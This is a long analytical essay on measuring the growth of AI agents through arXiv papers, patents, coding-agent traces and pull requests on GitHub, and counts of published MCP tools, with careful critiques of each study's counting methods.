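The vocabulary of software engineering research has changed within a few years. The blog Shape of Code (2026) examined 15,899 papers posted to arXiv's software-engineering category since January 2022. The phrase "large language model" seems to have peaked in titles around the end of 2024, and the abbreviation "LLM" possibly a year later. Research on the subject had not declined, and by February 2026 about 70% of new papers had a term for language models, AI or agents in the title or abstract. An analyst tracking only "LLM" might have concluded that interest was fading, and tracking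 only "agent" would have meant counting some renamed work as new.

If the share of the category's papers about language models or AI kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach 100% in about 18 months, though the blog's author expects growth to stop before then.

Keyword searches also return papers on other subjects. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) began with about 995 works and excluded 552 about "autonomous" devices and 389 about other kinds of AI, which left about 54, or 5%. Such false matches can hide growth. If those 54 papers doubled while the rest stayed constant, the total would rise by only 5%.

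*Emergence of Agentic AI* narrowed its set of records in a similar way. It had 2,608 after filtering and removing duplicates, 593 after screening titles and abstracts, and 72 after further screening. Reviewers also discard papers for reasons other than irrelevance, such as a missing full text, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the search. They do show that the number of search hits can be far larger than the number of relevant papers.

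A language model can help classify papers by topic. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a definition of a paper related to large language models and the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer-science conferences. The model identified 503 related papers from 2019 and 7,109 from 2024. Applying the same definition to every year allowed the method to recognise early papers that lacked today's keywords, and using a fixed set of conferences made it possible to calculate these papers' share of the total. The same approach would work for agents. Its weakness is that the model can misclassify papers, and Xia and colleagues do not report how often it did.

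### Papers written with AI

Agents can increase the number of papers by making them quicker to write, even if nobody does more research about agents. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, on arXiv papers. Among computer-science papers other than reviews, the share it flagged rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025, and among reviews it rose from 7.4% to 43.3%.

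Contaldi estimates that computer science on arXiv grew by about 24% a year in this period, or 54% over two years. By a rough calculation, leaving out the flagged papers, at the rates for non-reviews, reduces the two-year growth to about 22%. The true effect is probably much smaller, since many of these authors would have written their papers anyway and used AI only for the prose.

Counting papers by the wrong date can also suggest a flood of AI-written papers where there is none. In February 2026, the mathematician Peter Woit first reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) that hep-th, arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics, had 1,137 papers in January, up 73% from 659 a year earlier. A reader then pointed out that the search had used the date of each paper's latest revision. By original submission date, the figures were 617 and 544, a rise of 13%. Revision dates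 always favour recent months because a revised paper moves from its original month to the current one, and the latest months have not yet lost papers in this way.

Woit withdrew the claim of a near doubling but expected a real effect to be clear by the end of the year. Contaldi's later figures confirm this. Growth in hep-th papers, excluding those also listed in computer science, rose from 4.3% in the first nine months of 2025 to 21.6% in the same months of 2026.

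Contaldi used the whole arXiv record to test whether the growth rate of submissions had itself risen. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of monthly submissions, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays. He then looked for months when the slope changed, counting a change only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. He found two changes after the pandemic. The first, in mid-2022, came from the expansion of AI research, while growth outside computer science stayed at 8% a year until late 2025. The second, between December 2025 and February 2026, came from other fields. Papers with no computer-science listing were 17% above trend and mathematics papers 27% above, while papers in arXiv's AI category, cs.AI, fell slightly below trend.

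Contaldi links the second break to the release in late 2025 of models that can work autonomously for long periods. The rise was largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Mathematics papers outside computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and about two-thirds of that growth came from a larger number of authors. He did not try to identify which papers involved an agent, and he concedes that an unrelated change in the same fields would look similar. For his own paper, an agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours.

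*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) also supports the timing. It compares mathematics with a weighted mix of other arXiv fields that had tracked it closely until the end of 2025. From January to August 2026, mathematics was 11.9% above the mix. This is less than Contaldi's 27%, as expected, because the comparison fields were also growing unusually fast. Nee and colleagues also found that the share of mathematics authors with five or more submissions in those eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, so prolific authors did contribute to the growth.

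The surge distorts counts of papers about agents in two opposite ways. Thousands of extra mathematics papers lower the share of agent papers if it is measured against all of arXiv. Searching full texts inflates the count by including papers on any subject whose authors disclose using an AI agent.

arXiv has responded with new rules, which could distort the series further. Since 1 October 2026 each submitter may send in only two papers a month. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and 闻乐 reports that arXiv complained of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several. The cap has not yet reduced the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October at about 42,000 submissions, more than in September. Contaldi had expected a modest effect, because the cap can only affect papers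 with at least one author who appears on three or more that month. In mathematics that was 23.5% of papers in September.

Two earlier changes also affect the record. In October 2025 arXiv began requiring computer-science reviews and position papers to pass peer review before submission. Moderators had previously accepted them at their discretion, as The Decoder notes. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). The rule on reviews probably affects counts of agent papers more, since a new field attracts many surveys.

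Conference papers, at least in chip design, show less evidence of a shift to agentic research than preprints do. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, used AI to classify 8,420 papers from four conferences and two journals between 2022 and 2026. They excluded papers that were openly about language models or agents, then looked for signs that researchers were working with agents. Some measures rose, such as the output of 73 senior authors who published at three conferences in both 2025 and 2026, which went from 142 papers to 184. Others did not, and single-author papers, which had surged in mathematics, fell from six to one. Zhu and colleagues found no coherent pattern that would indicate a broad shift.

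They had reason to expect a change eventually, because they had used agents themselves in eight research trials, some with students who had never published. The most likely reason it hasn't appeared is delay. The deadline for the field's main 2026 conference was 19 November 2025, before the agent workflows of 2026 existed. Conference records will show any change later than arXiv does, so a forecaster who combines the two will date it less precisely.

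### Patents

Patents are closer than research papers to what companies hope to sell. IFI Claims, a patent-data firm, counted 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*. That was 83% more than three years earlier, or growth of about 22% a year. Agentic AI made up 15% of the total, or about 16,000 patents, up from 7% in the firm's previous analysis. Axios doesn't give a date for that analysis, so the two shares can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

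The figures for US patent applications are more useful. Agentic applications rose 40% in 2025 and 62% over two years, which implies a rise of about 16% in the first year (1.62 / 1.40 = 1.16). The growth rate rose, so "accelerate" in the headline is strictly correct, although two intervals are weak evidence. Even at 40% a year, applications would take about two years to double, far longer than the 7.6 months implied by the Google Scholar count.

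Patent counts also lag behind invention. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and a grant often takes two years or more. Most patents granted in 2025 therefore describe inventions from 2023 or earlier, when companies sold few agents. Either some inventors worked on agents early, or IFI Claims now classes as agentic many inventions that their owners described in other terms. Applications are more current, but if IFI Claims counts them by publication date, most of those counted for 2025 were first filed in 2023 and 2024.

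Some leading developers file few patent applications. OpenAI filed 27 US applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, while Samsung filed 682 for AI. IFI Claims told Axios that some AI companies rely more on trade secrets. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google filed the most US patent applications for agentic AI, so the patent counts mainly reflect how large, established companies protect their work.

### How to count papers about agents

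A better count of research would take five steps:

1. Fix a list of synonyms in advance, including older ones such as "LLM agent" and "autonomous agent" combined with "language model", and apply the whole list to every year. Publish the exact query, the fields it searches and the date of the search.
2. Divide by the papers of a field in which agent research actually appears, such as computer science, and report the raw count as well. A second denominator shows how much the result depends on the first.
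3. Merge duplicates, so that a preprint and its conference version count once, under the date of the first version. The authors of *Emergence of Agentic AI* removed 137 duplicates when they combined two databases. Nee and colleagues warn that adding up arXiv's lists for separate fields can count one paper several times.
4. Have people read a random sample from each year, drawn both from the papers that the search found and from those it missed.
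5. Mark every change in a database's coverage or rules, and leave out the latest months until the records are complete.

The fourth step makes it possible to correct for changing words. Dividing the number of relevant hits by the share of all agent papers that the search finds gives an estimate of the true total. In this invented example, a keyword catches on between one year and the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
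|---|---|---|
| Papers found by the search | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of them that are about agents | 60% | 70% |
| Relevant papers found | 600 | 2,100 |
| Share of all agent papers that the search finds | 50% | 87.5% |
| Estimated agent papers | 1,200 | 2,400 |

The number of keyword matches triples, but the number of papers about agents only doubles. If the total number of computer science papers grows by 24% in the same year, the share about agents rises by a factor of about 1.6.

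Reading 200 hits from each year would be enough to estimate the second row to within about six or seven percentage points. The fourth row is harder to estimate because agent papers are rare among those the search misses, and a random sample of a few hundred might contain only one or two. A language model could first sort the missed papers, as in Xia and colleagues' study, and people could then check samples of both the papers it accepted and those it rejected.

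## Coding agents in public software projects

Public code gives more direct evidence of agent use than research papers and patents, which show what people study and hope to sell, because coding agents leave traces in many of the projects they work on. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in roughly 128,000 established GitHub projects. By their lower estimate, the share that had adopted an agent rose from about 16% at the end of October 2025 to 26% in early April 2026.

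A project counts as an adopter here if it has at least one trace of an agent, whether it tried an agent once or has agents write nearly everything. Adoption therefore doesn't measure intensity (the share of a project's work that agents do) or usefulness (whether the resulting code is worth having).

### Commits, pull requests and the traces agents leave

Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and the history of changes to them. A commit is a set of changes recorded with a date, an author and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project's main version. Other people can comment on it or ask for changes before someone merges or rejects it.

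*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that agents leave in public software projects. The counts below come from its GitHub searches on 20 October 2025.

| Trace | How it arises | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance file | Developers store instructions that the agent reads before it starts work | CLAUDE.md | 110,000 |
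| Co-author line | The agent adds its own name to the commit message | Claude's address at Anthropic | 2.7 million |
| Branch name | The agent works on a parallel version of the code and names it by a fixed pattern | Names beginning "codex/" | 2.1 million |
| Label | The agent's platform tags the pull request | "codex" | 2.3 million |

Agents leave different traces. Claude Code signs its commits unless the user turns this off, while Codex does not sign them and shows up mainly in pull requests. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own GitHub accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A search for agent accounts alone would therefore miss three of the best-known agents.

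### From traces to an adoption rate

In August 2025, Robbes and colleagues listed projects with at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. They left out forks (copies of other projects). They have since returned to the list several times, and by February 2026 they were looking for 196 traces of 63 agents. To test the method, they checked flagged files, commits and pull requests by hand, about 400 of each, and found that no more than 2% of any group were clear mistakes.

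Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, give full figures for a rerun in April 2026, when 127,670 of the projects were still available. They reached their two estimates in four steps:

1. They looked for agent files and found them in 15,685 projects, or 12.29%.
2. They read each project's .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out of the repository. Another 3,083 projects named agent files there, which suggests that developers had such files on their own computers. This brought the total to 18,768, or 14.70%.
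3. They searched the commits and pull requests of the other 108,902 projects and found agent traces in 15,015. Adding these gives 33,783 adopters, the conservative estimate of 26.46%.
4. They estimated how many adopters leave no trace at all. Of the 18,768 projects from the first two steps, only 64.66% also had traces in their commits or pull requests. If the third step caught the same fraction of the agent users it was looking for, the real number there was 15,015 / 0.6466, or about 23,222. The total becomes 41,990, the high estimate of 32.89%.

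The fourth step is equivalent to a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, and catch a second batch. The fewer marked fish in the second batch, the larger the population must be. Here the first catch is the search for files and the second is the search for commits.

The method assumes that the two catches are independent, which is doubtful for software. Developers who hide agent files probably also turn off signatures, and projects that hide both would make even the high estimate too low. Some projects with a guidance file may have stopped using agents or never started, but the calculation still treats them as users whose commits went unrecognised, which raises the estimate. Robbes and colleagues consider an undercount more likely overall, but call the high estimate a very rough approximation.

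### Adoption in the older projects

| Date of search | Projects | Conservative estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | | 15% | 19% |
| End of October 2025 | 129,134 | 15.85% | 22.60% |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 | 22.20% | 28.66% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 | 26.46% | 32.89% |

The number of projects shrinks slightly because some disappear from public view. Otherwise the list stays the same, so new projects cannot explain the rise.

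Between the end of October and 21 February, the conservative estimate grew at a rate that would double it in about 7.6 months. From then until early April, the doubling time was about 5.6 months. These figures suggest that the growth rate itself rose, but I would not rely heavily on this, because the second interval lasted only six weeks and the method changed after October. In the October run, Robbes and colleagues searched the commits of a sample of 15,783 projects without agent files. Later they searched the commits of all such projects.

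The study also dated each project's adoption by its earliest trace of a coding agent. Projects adopted agents faster after the release of Claude Code in February 2025, and faster again from mid-May, when several companies launched agents. The pace slowed between September and December, and an earlier version of the study noted a possible slowdown. Adoption then picked up sharply at the start of 2026, soon after the release of more capable models, so a forecast that fitted a levelling-off curve to the autumn data would have been wrong within weeks.

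The series is slow to show any decline because Robbes and colleagues count every signed commit since January 2025. A project that tried Claude Code once in spring 2025 and then gave it up would still count as an adopter in April 2026.

### Why new projects need a separate line

In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes and colleagues applied the same filters to projects that began after 29 August 2025. Among these 12,794 projects, the conservative estimate was 71.83% and the high estimate was 76.15%. The paper gives 4 April 2025 as both the download date and the end of the period it covers, but the year should be 2026, because none of the new projects existed in April 2025.

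The 26% and 72% figures both date from April 2026 but describe different projects, so 72% should not be added to the table as the next point after 26%. The gap between them is a cohort effect, a difference between groups that started at different times. Someone who starts a project in 2026 can choose an agent on the first day, while an old project has established habits, existing code and maintainers who may object.

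Pooling the two groups would also mislead. Together they contain 42,973 adopters among 140,464 projects, or 30.6%. Comparing the old projects in February with the pooled set in April would show a rise of 8.4 percentage points, but adoption in the old projects rose by 4.3 points, and the rest would come from the change in the sample.

The filters probably exaggerate the difference as well. Most old projects had years to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, but the new ones had at most seven months, and agents make it easier to produce both. As a hypothetical example, if half of 1,000 new projects use agents, and 40% of those reach the thresholds in time but only 15% of the others do, the sample will contain 200 projects that use agents and 75 that don't. The measured adoption rate would then be 73% instead of the true 50%. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may favour projects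 that use agents.

One of their results fits this explanation. Among the new projects, the share with agent files, including files named only in .gitignore, falls from 72% for the youngest projects to 44% for those about half a year old. The rapid spread of agents over the winter would produce the same pattern, but projects that reach 100 commits within a few weeks are also unusual.

The new projects also differ in subject, and many are about agents, with topic labels such as "ai-agents", "claude-code" and "openclaw". Their developers are more likely than most to use the technology they are building, so the 72% partly reflects a boom in agent software. A few people also account for many of the projects. One developer created 110 repositories with agent traces in the period, more than Microsoft. The estimate therefore describes new, active projects that have attracted some attention, and may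 be well above the rate for new software in general.

### How much of the work agents do

Robbes and colleagues measured how intensively a project used agents by dividing its AI-assisted commits by all its human and AI-assisted commits since it adopted one. They call use "pervasive" when this share exceeds 20%, which it did in 41.2% of new projects and 21.1% of older ones.

The paper describes the first figure as a share of all new projects, but the figure is consistent with its other results only as a share of new projects with visible agent files. A share of all projects must also count those with other traces of agents and those with none. By my rough calculation from the paper's tables, agents contributed to more than a fifth of commits in about 27% of all new projects and 5% of all older ones. That makes the share for new projects more than five times the share for older ones, while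 the published percentages suggest it is twice as large.

Older projects can adopt agents widely and still use them for little of their work. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,226 projects that began before April 2020 and had received at least one pull request from an agent. Between June 2025 and August 2026, 906 of them (74%) had commits signed by Claude Code. Yet signed commits from all five agents in the study made up about 6% of the total. Because of how the projects were chosen, the 74% is not an estimate of adoption across GitHub. The 6% leaves out Codex, whose commits the researchers could not identify.

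The share of commits that are AI-assisted is an imperfect measure of how much work agents do. In their February run, Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines of code, compared with 11 for a human one. Agents could therefore have written far more than 20% of the new code in a project where 20% of commits are AI-assisted. Their share could also be lower than 20%, because a developer may have planned, edited or largely rewritten the code in a commit credited to an agent.

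### Traces that users can switch off

If a constant share of users hid their agents, every estimate would be too low but the growth rate would be right. Changes in habits and default settings are a more serious problem for measuring a trend. Horikawa and colleagues note that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. Each change could raise or lower the number of signed commits even if people worked the same way as before.

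Some projects forbid crediting the coding agent in commit messages. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, analysed the guidance files of popular projects in October 2026. Among files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting the agent and 3.5% required it. For pull requests, however, more files required disclosure of AI use than prohibited disclosure.

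Robbes and colleagues found another sign that traces of agents can vanish while people keep using them. They examined the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in AI-assisted commits. In half of them, someone had added or edited an agent file after the signed commits stopped.

They suspect that hidden use is especially common in new projects. The median commit they classed as human added 29 lines in new projects and 10 in older ones, and they consider such a large increase in human output implausible. I find this less convincing than they do. People starting a project write whole features from scratch, while those maintaining an old one often change a few lines, so new projects may have had larger commits even before agents existed. Comparing these new projects with the first months of projects started in 2020 would largely show whether they did.

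Unsigned agent commits are also hard to identify from their content. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from known agent commits and trained detectors to recognise them, mostly by their long messages and large changes. When agent commits were as rare as in the real data, roughly 6% of the total, only about a third of the commits the best detector flagged came from agents. With so many more human commits, even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct finds. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that counts of signed commits are a lower bound on agent activity.

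### AIDev and the count of agent pull requests

Another approach is to collect the pull requests themselves. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents, covering 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. It also provides reviews, comments and code changes for a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars.

The dataset is better suited to studying how agents contribute than to comparing their popularity. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the first version, in which Codex accounted for 411,621 of 456,535 pull requests, or 90%, although OpenAI had released it only that May. In repositories with more than 500 stars, Codex had 2,686 pull requests and Devin had 2,729. Most of Codex's early pull requests therefore went to little-known projects, which the star thresholds used in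 other studies would exclude.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports only 459 Claude Code pull requests in the smaller AIDev set, or 1.4%, compared with 21,799 for Codex. Yet in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics*, Robbes and colleagues report that Claude Code had the highest adoption of any agent. Its share of AIDev is low because it worked through commits and had no pull-request feature until the end of September 2025. If AIDev's curators extend the series past that date, Claude Code's share will jump partly because the product changed.

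### Counts from the second half of 2026

The most recent figures come from GitHub and appeared alongside its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million of these in September, about six times as many as in March.

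The number of pull requests that agents started rose sixfold in six months, doubling about every 2.3 months. Their share of all pull requests took nearly five months to double, because the total also grew. The March figures imply a total of roughly 108 million pull requests, and the September figures imply up to 275 million. Pull requests that GitHub did not attribute to agents may also have risen, from about 90 million to 165 million, though some of those could be agent work that it failed to recognise.

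Commits have also increased sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. This is evidence of heavy agent use, but it is a poor measure of how many developers or projects use agents. One person running several agents at once can produce many commits, and an agent that commits after every small step will produce more commits for the same work.

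Independent counts are lower than GitHub's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17.2% of pull requests across about 1,150 repositories in the second quarter of 2026. That is close to GitHub's figure for March, but GitHub's share must have been rising through the quarter. Outsiders can also count only AI use that leaves visible traces, whereas GitHub runs both the platform and one of the main agents.

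Zarzycki's census of 16 October 2026 is the newest count of adoption by project. It covers 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars in thirteen programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. The rate was 23.2% in the group with the fewest stars and 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most. By language, it ranged from 13.0% for C projects to 40.8% for TypeScript projects.

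The closest comparison for Zarzycki's 26.3% is the 12.29% of older projects that had visible agent files in April. This suggests substantial growth, though Zarzycki's projects are much more popular on average, and nobody has published an April figure for the same group. The conservative April estimate for older projects is almost identical to 26.3%, but this doesn't show that adoption stalled for six months, because Zarzycki counted only two kinds of file, while Robbes and colleagues also counted other files, commits and pull requests.

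### Whether the code is useful

More pull requests help a project only if the changes are good, and maintainers have to spend time checking them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 24.2% of agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller set received a formal review, and 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than their author's. Some of the rest may have been simple changes that developers had already checked on their own computers, so a missing review does not prove that nobody read the code.

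A merge means that someone accepted the change, but merge rates depend heavily on how an agent works. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics*, by Robbes and colleagues, cites figures from October 2025 showing that developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's. Codex users typically revise the work in private before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. Merge rates also don't measure how much revision a change needs. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests underwent further changes, such as bug fixes.

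Adoption also seems to have had little lasting effect on the pace of projects. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compares activity before and after open-source projects adopted AI. Commits rose briefly and then declined, although the decline in the main group was not statistically significant. Code quality showed no sign of a broad fall, and testing hardly changed. The projects were already getting busier before adoption, so some of the later decline may be a return to normal activity. Counting commits could also miss a gain in output, because AI-assisted commits tend to be larger.

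Developers' impressions of how much time a tool saves them are unreliable. Robbes and colleagues describe an experiment from early 2025 in which programmers using Cursor thought it had cut their working time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer. Agents have improved enormously since then, so the result should not be applied to those of late 2026. It does show that people can adopt a tool and keep using it before it saves them any time.

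## Tools published for agents to use

Coding agents can do much of their work with files and commands, but an agent that books meetings or pays invoices needs access to other programs. It usually gets this access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Many MCP tools are public, so researchers can count them. The main study of their growth found about 5,000 in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Some of this growth came from developers moving existing connections to the new standard, and many of the published tools do not work.

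### What an MCP server does

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an agent to use a calendar and a payment service had to write a connector for each, and developers of other agents had to write their own. Connecting 10 agents to 100 services could take 1,000 connectors. MCP is a shared standard, so each service needs one MCP server, a small program that offers tools to agents, and each agent needs one program that connects to these servers. Connecting the same 10 agents and 100 services then takes 110 programs.

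Suppose a user asks an agent to put a dentist's appointment in their calendar:

1. The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, connects to a calendar server and requests its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs. A tool for creating events might need a title, a date and a time.
3. The loop then runs as usual, except that the harness passes the model's tool call to the server, which makes the entry and returns the result.

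Some servers are packages that users download and run on their own computers. Others run on a company's computers, and agents reach them over the internet without downloading anything.

### How the study counted tools

*How are AI agents used?* is the work of Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Stein built the count in three steps:

1. He searched GitHub for projects with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (the file that introduces a project). He added the entries in Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and in two popular lists. This gave 73,338 candidates.
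2. He removed duplicates and projects without stars. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each README to check that the project was a real server and not, say, a list of links.
3. He kept the servers whose documentation clearly described their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine each.

Stein dated every tool to the month in which its server first appeared. For servers created before October 2025, he used the README as it stood on 1 October 2025. A server that began with two tools in December 2024 and had 20 by the following October would therefore add 20 to the total for December 2024. This makes the early totals too high and the measured growth too low. Survivorship bias has the opposite effect, as it does in the AI Agent Index, because the search could not find servers that their developers had deleted.

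### Growth from a near-zero base

The number of public tools rose from 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase, or 5.2 doublings. Stein describes the interval as a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.3 months. If it was closer to 13 months, as the dates suggest, the doubling time was 2.5 months.

Monthly downloads grew even faster, from about 80,000 to 14 million, doubling every 1.7 months on average. Stein fitted an exponential curve to the monthly downloads and put a 95% interval around it using a bootstrap, which refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data to see how much the result varies. The interval reflects scatter from month to month, but not faults that affect every month, such as the omission of servers that have no download data. He didn't fit a curve to the number of tools, so the estimate that it doubled every 2.3 to 2.5 months is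 based on two readings and has no interval.

An average doubling time can also hide a slowdown. Stein counted 78 million downloads in total, but growth at a constant rate from 80,000 a month to 14 million would have produced only about 43 million. The months in between must have had more downloads than a constant rate would produce, so growth was faster than average at first and slower later.

Rapid early growth is normal for a new standard. MCP was about two months old in January 2025, so even modest adoption would have multiplied its small base many times over. The average growth rate since then depends heavily on the starting month and is a poor guide to growth in early 2026.

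### Old connections under a new standard

Agents had tools before MCP existed. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites an earlier project, ToolLLM, that trained language models to use more than 16,000 existing APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another). If agents could use 16,000 tools in January 2025 in addition to those on MCP, and all of them later moved to MCP, the number of tools available to agents would have grown 8.5-fold, from about 21,000 to 177,000. The doubling time would be 4.2 months, instead of 2.5 months for MCP tools alone. This is only an illustration, because one API can supply several tools and nobody has measured how many connectors moved to MCP.

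A new MCP server can offer a connection that other software already had. For example, in December 2024 a developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar, which other programs had been able to use for years. The server was also an early sign of what large companies would offer. According to Stein, Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

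Some of the growth is more than repackaging. Bloomberry (2026), a company blog, tracked servers that companies run for outside users and found 425 at the end of August 2025 and 1,412 in February 2026. Half of the companies had no public API, so their servers probably gave outside agents new access. These servers doubled about every three and a half months, more slowly than public tools as a whole. They may be a better guide to serious investment, because a company has to keep such a server running, while anyone can publish a project on GitHub and stop maintaining it.

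### From reading data to taking action

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do:

- **Perception tools** read data, for example by searching for concert tickets.
- **Reasoning tools** process information, for example by running a calculation or breaking a task into steps.
- **Action tools** change something outside the agent. They edit files, send emails or transfer cryptocurrency.

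To test this, Stein had 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each label 100 items. They agreed with the model 81% of the time. They also agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Random labelling errors are unlikely to have caused this rise, since they tend to make real changes look smaller. Most of the rise probably happened while downloads were still low. Action tools made up 64.8% of downloads over the whole period, almost exactly their share in the final month, so their share must have levelled off well before then.

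A few products may account for much of the change. The download data came from two package registries, and 13 servers received 79.3% of the downloads on NPM, while 13 on PyPI received 42.9%. Stein attributes the rise mainly to tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. He counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, although an agent might use only one. Perception tools still outnumbered action tools among published tools, regardless of downloads, by 51% to 36%.

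General-purpose tools, which give an agent access to an open environment such as the web, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. This evidence is weaker because the human judges often disagreed about which tools were general-purpose (kappa was 0.3). Stein's fitted curve levels off at 55%, but the 95% interval for that ceiling runs from 50% to 100%, so the eventual share is very uncertain.

Payment tools are the main example of high-stakes growth in the study, which was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. The number of servers that could execute payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Payment servers seem to have grown about as fast as everything else, since the number of all tools rose 36-fold. If each server had nine tools, the 4,888 tools of January 2025 would have come from about 530 servers, 9% of them for payments. The share in February 2026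 was 8%.

A regulator may still care more about the number than the share, particularly since Stein found a trend towards tools that move cryptocurrency directly. A mistaken cryptocurrency transfer can be impossible to reverse. Stein also reports that high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern across occupations would predict, but this means little because that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

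### Agents that build tools for agents

Coding agents now help to write many of the servers that other agents use. Stein estimated that the share of new servers built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, based on traces such as signed commits from a project's first 30 days. Part of this rise may come from AI help becoming easier to detect, since Claude Code, which signs its commits, accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers and was not yet out in January 2025.

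Stein's method also misses a lot of AI use. In a sample of 197 projects, the detector Pangram flagged 85 READMEs as AI-written, but Stein's method had found traces of AI help in only 24 of those projects. The two methods look for different things, and a developer can write the code by hand but have a chatbot write the documentation.

If agents make tools cheaper to build, and agents with more tools can do more, growth could reinforce itself. But the data do not support the conclusion, in the institute's summary of *How are AI agents used?*, that human developers no longer limit the creation of tools. A single configuration file was enough for a server to count as AI-assisted, and a person may still have had the idea, directed the work and decided to publish the result.

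AI assistance also seems to have had a limited effect on the total number of tools so far. AI-assisted servers average about 11.7 tools each, compared with 8.1 for other servers. Excluding the AI-assisted servers leaves 113,000 tools, still 23 times the total for January 2025. Most of the growth would therefore have happened without them, unless the undetected use of AI was very large.

Stein points out that better coding agents could eventually reduce the number of public tools. An agent that can write reliable tools when it needs them has no reason to look for them in a registry, and nobody has to publish them. A fall in the count could then mean that agents had become more capable.

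### Counts after February 2026

Later counts are much higher. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) combined directories, package registries and code searches in June 2026. Tang and colleagues collected listings from 17 marketplaces for a paper that appeared in October.

| Date | Study | Servers | Tools | How the count differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Stein | 19,388 | 177,436 | At least one star; tools taken from READMEs |
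| June 2026 | Tounoussi and colleagues | 78,302 candidates | 284,845 records | Includes false matches; a tool can appear twice |
| October 2026 | Tang and colleagues | 124,267 | 1,328,233 | Far more marketplaces; tools taken from source code |

The number of tools rises 7.5-fold in eight months from the first row to the last, which would mean a doubling time of about 2.8 months. The studies counted such different things that the apparent match with the earlier trend may be a coincidence. June's 78,302 candidates are close in number to the 73,338 that Stein had before his checks removed three-quarters of them.

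The studies also categorize tools by purpose differently. Stein put 67% of tools under software and other IT work. Tang and colleagues put 15% under software development, but they have separate categories for infrastructure, data, security, the web and AI, much of which would fall under Stein's single heading. The lower figure therefore does not mean that developers turned to other fields in 2026.

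Counts of a single directory at two dates avoid some of these problems, but they can still mislead because the trend differs between directories. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*, which cites data from April 2026, gives over 23,000 servers for the directory Glama and over 21,000 for MCP.so. Tang and colleagues later collected about 61,000 listings from Glama, more than double the earlier count, and about 18,000 from MCP.so, a decrease.

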